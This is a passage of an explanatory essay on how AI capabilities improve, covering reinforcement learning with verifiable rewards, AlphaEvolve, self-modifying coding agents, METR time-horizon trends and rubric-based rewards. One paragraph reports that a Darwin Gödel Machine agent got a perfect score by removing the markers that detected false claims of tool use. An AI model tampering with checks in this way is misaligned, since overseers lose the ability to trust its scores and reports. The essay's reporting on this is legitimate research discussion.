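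Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient use of compute for leading models, and that much of the measured gain of reasoning models came from letting them think for longer before answering. Reinforcement learning does give little training signal per token. In the usual set-up of Khatri and colleagues, an attempt could run to 14,336 tokens and received a single pass or fail, whereas pretraining gets a loss from every token. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking, because successive public models differ in their pretraining, later training and test settings all at once. Longer thinking can also improve later models, because developers can keep the long answers that pass a check and train the next model on them.

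### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

A model that used to solve a problem once in a thousand attempts and now solves it nine times in ten has improved, but researchers disagree about whether it has gained an ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$.

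Suppose a base model (one that has not yet had this training) solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models scored higher as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

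Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes after many attempts, so the researchers read the solutions. In one test, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models find solutions more reliably but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k across the range of k.

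Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the total can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. On two hard sets of problems, their model's pass@1 was 37.3% after five passes through the training data and 37.7% after twenty, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number of problems went from solved to unsolved.

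They then trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, from which GRPO learns nothing. Their version scored each wrong attempt −1 without subtracting the group's average, so each update pushed the model away from the wrong answers it had just produced. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, but that is only three more problems out of thirty. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. The refined method does much more to prevent the loss of old solutions than to find new ones.

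It is also hard to tell new abilities from old ones. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a problem that looks newly solvable may have been solvable before, but only rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small gains in accuracy per step, which lengthen the tasks a model can finish, can also let it solve problems that were practically out of reach. On a task with 50 independent steps, a model with 80% accuracy on each step succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. The steps are the same, but anyone who can run a hundred attempts can now expect to find a solution.

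Studies of the models' internals provide evidence for both views. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and takes this as evidence that training builds some reasoning behaviour from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which outputs a model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible, since a model could acquire new reasoning habits without changing how it represents those errors.

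Researchers agree more widely that the starting model matters. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, and notes theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already produces good answers sometimes. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no pretrained model to start from in 2017, when it reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only score. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so it could learn from both wins and losses at every stage, whereas a language model keeps failing at a problem far beyond its ability.

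The evidence best supports the view that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and that enough reliability lets a model do things it effectively couldn't do before. But the most detailed experiments used small models and short runs. Chen and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training or extended interaction with an environment would change the result. Khatri and colleagues cite one run of 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 1.5 billion weights that reportedly produced solution strategies beyond the base model's.

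### Evolutionary search keeps rare successes

A search over programs can use an unreliable model because a good program has to appear only once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an improvement, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. The search saves that program and builds on it, without changing the model's weights.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, works this way. A language model edits the candidates, and the user typically provides the evaluator, the program that scores each one, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

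Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The first program might place the circles in a grid. The evaluator runs it, checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and adds up the radii to get a score. The language model receives the program and its score and proposes a change, perhaps a step that nudges each circle into free space. If the score goes up, the new program becomes a likely starting point for later changes.

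*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied the system to code that computes on encrypted data. A program can return to the database only if it produces correct results, however fast it is, because a program that does nothing would be the fastest. The system also protects variety, for instance by running several separate populations or by keeping the best program of each length or complexity. Otherwise, descendants of one early success could fill the database.

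In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that it has also been used to schedule work in data centres and design circuits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also cites new proofs that certain optimisation problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately.

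The approach doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also outperformed two other open systems on six of nine when all three had the same budget.

Writing the evaluator is often the hard part. It has to run quickly, since the search calls it thousands of times, and it has to rule out every worthless way of scoring well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which hidden constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Some became clear only after the search produced something that met the stated goal but was still wrong. With automatic selection, the experts didn't have to invent the solutions themselves, but they had to define much more precisely what counted as one.

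### Agents that rewrite their own code

In AlphaEvolve, people build the system that proposes changes. An agent that edits its own code might improve that system too, so each gain makes the next one easier. The idea goes back to 2003, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help. *Goedel Machines* shows that such rewrites would be optimal, within the limits of what can be proved, but in practice almost no useful change to an AI system comes with a proof.

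In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and gives a language model the record of one of that agent's failures. The language model proposes an improvement, and the agent implements it in its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Only the tools and instructions around the language model change, not its weights.

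The probability of picking an agent as the next parent is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s - 0.5))}{1 + c}$$

where $s$ is its benchmark score, $c$ is the number of children it already has, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve. An agent that solves half its tasks and has three children is about as likely to be picked as a childless one that solves 30%. The rule thus favours high scores but keeps returning to neglected branches.

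After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' additions included more precise editing tools and a step that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The changes also helped on another benchmark and with another model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

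*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) found no sign in the public logs that the agents' edits were aimed at the failure they were shown. The system had picked that failure at random, so the paper could compare how often an edit fixed it with how often the edit fixed the agent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the rate was 8.3% for the failure shown and 11.6% for the others. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

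Selection may explain most of the rise in score. A simulation by He used edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits, and chose which agents to build on by the system's own rules. The best simulated agent typically scored 51%, against 50% in the real run. This shows that well-aimed edits aren't needed to explain the rise, though it doesn't rule out useful diagnosis. He's experiments with small models showed that relevant feedback can sometimes direct a repair.

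Self-editing also produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded in producing one when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. Better editors therefore supplied more candidates, though He found no evidence that better agents made better edits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its checks. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as one for running tests. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims.

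A score can mislead without such tampering. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise a score measured under a time limit while lowering the number of tasks the agent would solve with unlimited time. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count, so it scores zero. If each update makes one of these tasks fast enough to count and breaks another, ten updates raise the score to ten but cut the number of tasks the agent can solve from 20 to ten. The paper recommends occasionally retesting with a longer time limit.

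### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that the best coder is also the best parent. Animal breeders have long known that the best performer may not be the best parent. They also need a way to judge animals that can't be measured directly. Bulls give no milk, for example, so dairy farmers judge them by how much their daughters produce. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) applies the same principle to AI agents, judging them by their descendants.

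Their criterion pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{score of a lineage} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{all tests they took}}$$

Say agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 20 and 22, while agent B passes only 24 but its children pass 30 and 33. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to build on B, even though A's own score is higher (50% against 40%), because B and its children together pass 48% of their tests, against 40% for A and its children. The system picks agents partly at random, with more randomness when there are few results, so that a bad start doesn't rule out a promising lineage.

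To test the criterion, Wang and colleagues measured how well it predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out the results most directly tied to the answer. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.28 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's criterion and 0.44 for that of SICA, another self-improving agent. These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. With equal weights, the gap is much smaller, with correlations of 0.51 for Wang and colleagues' criterion, 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 0.44 for SICA's.

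A better prediction should mean faster improvement. In breeding theory, the expected gain per generation is proportional to the correlation between the selection criterion and what the parents pass on, if everything else stays the same. All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests to spend:

| System | Score on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
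| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

For the same number of tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained a quarter more than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and one and a half times as much on Polyglot. The SWE-bench lead is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used 2.4 times as much computing time on SWE-bench, partly because it schedules tests less efficiently. It tests each new agent in full before moving on, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine can test any agent at any time.

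Zhang and colleagues found a larger contrast when they made the system always edit its latest working agent, whatever its score. This version started from the same 20% but never got above 23.3% in 80 rounds, while the version that favoured high scorers reached 50%. In He's analysis, the average edit changed the score by only 0.1 percentage points in the first version and 1.1 in the second. The edits varied less without the archive, so selection may not account for the whole difference. Still, the rule for choosing which agent to edit clearly affected how fast the system improved, not just which agent it ended up with.

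Later systems have changed other parts of the loop. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but gives the editor more evidence, such as how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. It raised an open model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without retraining the model. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reduces testing by having a language model compare pairs of agents and predict which branches deserve more work. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, which people wrote by hand for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

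A rising score doesn't show that an agent has become better at improving agents. To test this, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes giving an old and a new improver the same starting point and budget, then comparing what they produce. Such comparisons are rare and have had mixed results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes STOP, an improver whose improved version helped when run on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. In another test, an agent discovered by automatic search and one designed by people each had three runs as the improver, and their final scores were 0.780 and 0.782.

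## Do tasks with clear criteria improve fastest?

Reinforcement learning and program search both work best with fast, accurate scores, so AI should improve fastest at tasks that have them. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei stated this as a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

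Wei starts by observing that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key for a competition maths problem or a thorough set of tests for code.

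He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: it takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable checking: many solutions can go through at once.
4. Low noise: the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Graded scores: it is easy to rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

The fifth is the least demanding, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a graded score.

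Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But he says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers would therefore see a long list of solved, easily checked benchmarks even if AI had improved just as fast at tasks that are hard to check.

It would count against the law if developers trained hard on an easily checked task known to be solvable and made little progress, or if a hard-to-check task improved as fast as easily checked ones for the same effort. A single unsolved problem isn't enough, because the law covers only solvable problems and nobody knows in advance which open problems are solvable.

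### The trend on tasks that programs score

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, is a widely followed measure of progress on checkable work. Its estimated growth rate depends on the tasks and the period:

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite (March 2025) | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days, or about 7 months | 3.6 times |
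| Original suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first five rows come from METR's account of Time Horizon 1.1. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives the doubling time for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal adds that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

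Part of the speed-up between the two suites came from the change in tasks rather than from the models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. Leading models' horizons also rose from under 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That range covers most of the 2-to-30-minute stretch where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, so some of the fast growth in those years was unusually easy. This doesn't explain the latest figure, because horizons have since grown from hours to days.

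The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The true rate could be different if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that METR's method of fitting curves makes a steady exponential almost inevitable. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests otherwise. It fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's horizons and three other measures, then checked how well each predicted later results. On METR's data, two separate trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did better than a steady exponential, so the method can show a change of pace when there is one.

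Progress also accelerated on two of Epoch's other measures, an index of many benchmarks and an index of maths tests. Across the three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. This fits the verifier's law, since developers were training reasoning models heavily on checkable problems. But over the same few months, developers also began giving models more time to think, and Epoch couldn't separate the two causes.

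Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up. In this test, models write machine-learning code that a program scores, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on such restricted conditions, though only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison. If that explanation is right, a clear criterion does little to speed up progress until developers train models to meet it.

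Forecasts based on whether checks are available have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress on easily checked programming tasks, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was between two and four hours, depending on the task suite, and he judged that progress had been only about 50% faster than before.

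Five months later, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, erred in the other direction when she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The working week that Faisal reports is near the top of her range, although METR measured it on different tasks. Forecasters could expect fast progress because software is easy to check, but they couldn't work out the rate from that alone.

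### Comparing domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same measure to nine existing benchmarks. Only overall scores were available for most of them, so METR estimated many of the horizons by assuming that success rates fell as steeply with task length as they did on METR's own tasks.

| Domain | Benchmark | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
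| Software and AI research | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competition maths | Mock AIME | 50 minutes to over 200 | About 3 months |
| Other maths, science questions and competitive programming | MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench | 50 minutes to over 200 | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen and web pages | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the domains above |
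| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

For questions about videos, METR found that length hardly affected difficulty, so a time horizon had no clear meaning.

At these rates, competition maths improved 16-fold a year and self-driving by about 50%. Wei suggests that progress is faster in the digital world because each round of trial and error takes less time. A program can check thousands of maths answers in the time a car takes to complete one journey. But driving also requires making already rare mistakes even rarer, and a carmaker's budget and methods differ from those of a company training language models. One slow domain isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

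Computer use shows that two tasks can improve at the same rate while one stays far behind the other. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. OSWorld traced 75% of failures on its tasks to inaccurate mouse clicks. Computer use was clearly scored and improved fast, but its level stayed low because one weak skill caused many tasks to fail.

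The comparison provides little evidence about work that is hard to check, since almost everything in it is easy to score. METR itself warns that this makes it easy to improve performance on benchmarks through reinforcement learning. The benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

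Mathematics has the most reliable automatic check. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. The check is objective, fast and almost free of noise, and computers can check many proofs at once. It lacks only a graded score, because a proof is either complete or not.

AI improved very quickly at tasks with clear criteria in 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). In November, OpenAI's models disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get between two corners of a high-dimensional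 shape. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

These are the strongest results in favour of the verifier's law. They also show that, even with a proof checker, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof did not properly credit the human work it built on.

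Mathematical progress also includes proofs that people checked without a program. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a decades-old problem, finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and did the verification and simplification themselves. A reliable check helps identify a solution, but the solution may still be hard to find. A proof settling P versus NP would be as easy to check as any of these proofs, but nobody has found one.

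### Freelance work that people judge

The best evidence against the law comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

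Percentages near zero are hard to compare with time horizons, but odds make a rough comparison possible. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplies the odds of success by 27. Under METR's curve, the odds of success on a task that takes people a time $t$ are

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon. If $h$ doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 12-fold in the same 13 months. With $\beta = 0.86$, which is about METR's average, this multiplies the odds on any given task by $12^{0.86}$, or about nine.

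By this measure, agents improved faster at freelance projects that people judged than at software tasks that programs scored. The two sets of tasks differ too much for the exact ratio to be meaningful. Fixing one common problem, such as trouble with a type of file, could also have raised scores on many projects at once. But these results give no sign that agents improved more slowly at human-judged work.

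A defender of the law could reply that a program can check many parts of a freelance project, such as whether a game runs or a spreadsheet adds up, and that training on those parts would improve the whole project. This is plausible, but if it is true, the law is much less useful for predicting which jobs AI will be slow to learn, because most jobs have some parts a program can check.

### Tasks that need judgment

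METR's November 2026 update included tasks that are much harder to break into checkable parts. In one, reported by Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation has almost none of Wei's properties, so his law predicts the poor results. Experts can disagree about which designs are good, judging a design takes time and skill, and its flaws may not show until someone uses it.

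Models' designs have nonetheless improved. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so this bar is apparently lower than usefulness to an expert. The two ratings also can't yield a doubling time, because a slight improvement and a tenfold one could both move a model from the first label to the second. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

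Testing a single model on different kinds of task avoids the problem of comparing different systems. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. So the model was very good at meeting a criterion that METR supplied but weak at choosing one itself. One research task is thin evidence, but later assessments made the same distinction. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

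### Work inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how agents perform on research tasks that its staff assign. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

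This contrast evidently reflects difficulty as well as checkability. Agents usually failed at writing complex inference code, even though a program can test whether the code gives the right outputs and how fast it runs. Writing it requires detailed knowledge of how a company's systems fit together.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon.

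In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data discredit the famous trend lines. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks suggest for the same models. The benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimated a benchmark length of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes. He attributes the gap to the need for mechanical scoring, which leads benchmark designers to choose clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

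A large gap between benchmarks and daily work is very likely real, but the 33-fold estimate is unreliable. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap also depends on the success rate used. If agents in daily work succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take about three hours, their 50% horizon on METR's curve is a little over two hours, about 11 times their 80% horizon. On METR's own tasks, the 50% horizon is typically five times the 80% horizon. The 33-fold gap at 80% success would therefore shrink to about 15-fold at 50%.

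Some assigned tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam says he has received. If one in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, this cuts the agent's 80% horizon by a little more than half, which explains only a small part of the gap.

Differences in who was timed could explain much more of the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers working on the same code. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own researchers, a 12-minute task there might take one of METR's testers between one and three and a half hours. Most of the gap could then come from timing different people rather than from how easily the results can be checked.

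Forecasts depend less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. METR's comparison of domains did not settle whether real tasks lag benchmarks by a constant factor or improve more slowly. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmarks by 18 months. If real work improves more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer.

Naam argues for the second possibility because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. But that is a short period at one company, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If staff assign harder work as agents get better, the success rate for two-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents improve quickly.

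### Data, money and what gets measured

Easily checked tasks tend to have other advantages. Programming and mathematics have an enormous written record for models to learn from in pretraining. AlphaZero learned without such a record, but the rules of chess and Go gave it a perfect simulation to practise in, which most work doesn't have.

Developers have also invested heavily in these fields. Epoch notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration centre on programming and maths, which AI companies have explicitly tried to improve. That investment results partly from checkability, because companies spend more where training works, and partly from other causes, such as the high price of programmers' time and the companies' own need for code. The results for WeirdML V2 suggest that the investment makes a difference even among tasks that a program can score.

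Checkable tasks usually come with complete instructions too. In discussing the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that last months require collaboration. An agent that fails at collaborative work may lack information that colleagues pass on in conversation. Training on a better score wouldn't supply that information, though training in realistic teams might teach the agent to ask for it.

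The hardest confound to remove is measurement. Showing a smooth trend requires many tasks, repeated attempts and a scoring rule that stays the same for years, and automatic checks make all of these possible. METR also considers it plausible that people build benchmarks for fields where progress is about to happen. If models improved at designing evaluations exactly as fast as they improved at coding, but experts judged only ten designs a year, a rise from 10% useful to 20% would be one extra design, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

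A fairer comparison would have people judge successive models' work on the same projects by the same standard, and have a program score the models on other tasks of similar length. The Remote Labor Index provides the human-judged part of that comparison, and its score rose about as steeply in its first 13 months as any automatic score.

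## Can work that is hard to check be given a usable criterion?

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended, such as creative writing, advice and explanation. This work has no answer key. If training needs an automatic check, models will improve quickly at it only as far as skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. But developers can train on it directly if they can build a good enough score for it. AI research is an important test case, because only part of it is easy to score, and faster AI research would speed up progress at everything else.

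### When checking is harder than producing

Wei's law starts from tasks such as sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but checking that a given number is the product of exactly two primes generally requires factoring it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

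Those who expect checking to be manageable reply that nobody has to judge every possible candidate. A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. Whoever multiplied the primes can supply them along with the product. So the difficulty of checking depends partly on what the producer has to supply. *Rethinking Verifiability* gives an example from competition maths. A bare answer is easy to check against an answer key. Without the key, checking it is almost as hard as solving the problem, though seeing the written working makes it easier.

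This reply is weaker for claims that cover every case. Running an attack can confirm a reported security hole in a program, but confirming that the program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack. Other AI systems can look for holes, so that people only have to confirm what they find, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. A flaw that fooled every checker would also never become a known failure of checking, so a shortage of known failures is weak evidence that checking works.

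Training makes work harder to check even if nobody is trying to hide anything. It reinforces whatever passes the check, including work whose flaws the checker misses. A check that is reliable on ordinary work can therefore be unreliable on work selected to pass it.

Motwani and colleagues measured the gap between how well models judge fiction and how well they write it. A small model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, then preferred the picks to single drafts more than half the time, even when the small model had only two drafts to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for a model with 8 billion weights than for one with 4 billion. By GPT-5.2's standard, at least, the models could recognise better writing than they usually produced.

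### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer. A judge model then used the rubrics to score another model's attempts. In one version, the reward was

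$$r = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric might have one item of each kind: giving a correct dose, saying when to see a doctor, explaining how the medicine works, and not recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that gives the dose and avoids aspirin but omits the other two items scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that meets the first three items but recommends aspirin scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, so training would favour the dangerous answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking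 for a single rating.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, that version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a plain 1-to-10 rating. A similar experiment in science gave a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so the benefit wasn't confined to tests that use rubrics.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, tested on 1,000 others, and varied what the judge had to work with:

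| What the judge had | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than a reference answer alone, but the margin was only 0.3 points. Rubrics clearly helped when they drew on expert knowledge. Someone still has to know what a good answer contains, though a model can turn that knowledge into thousands of checklists.

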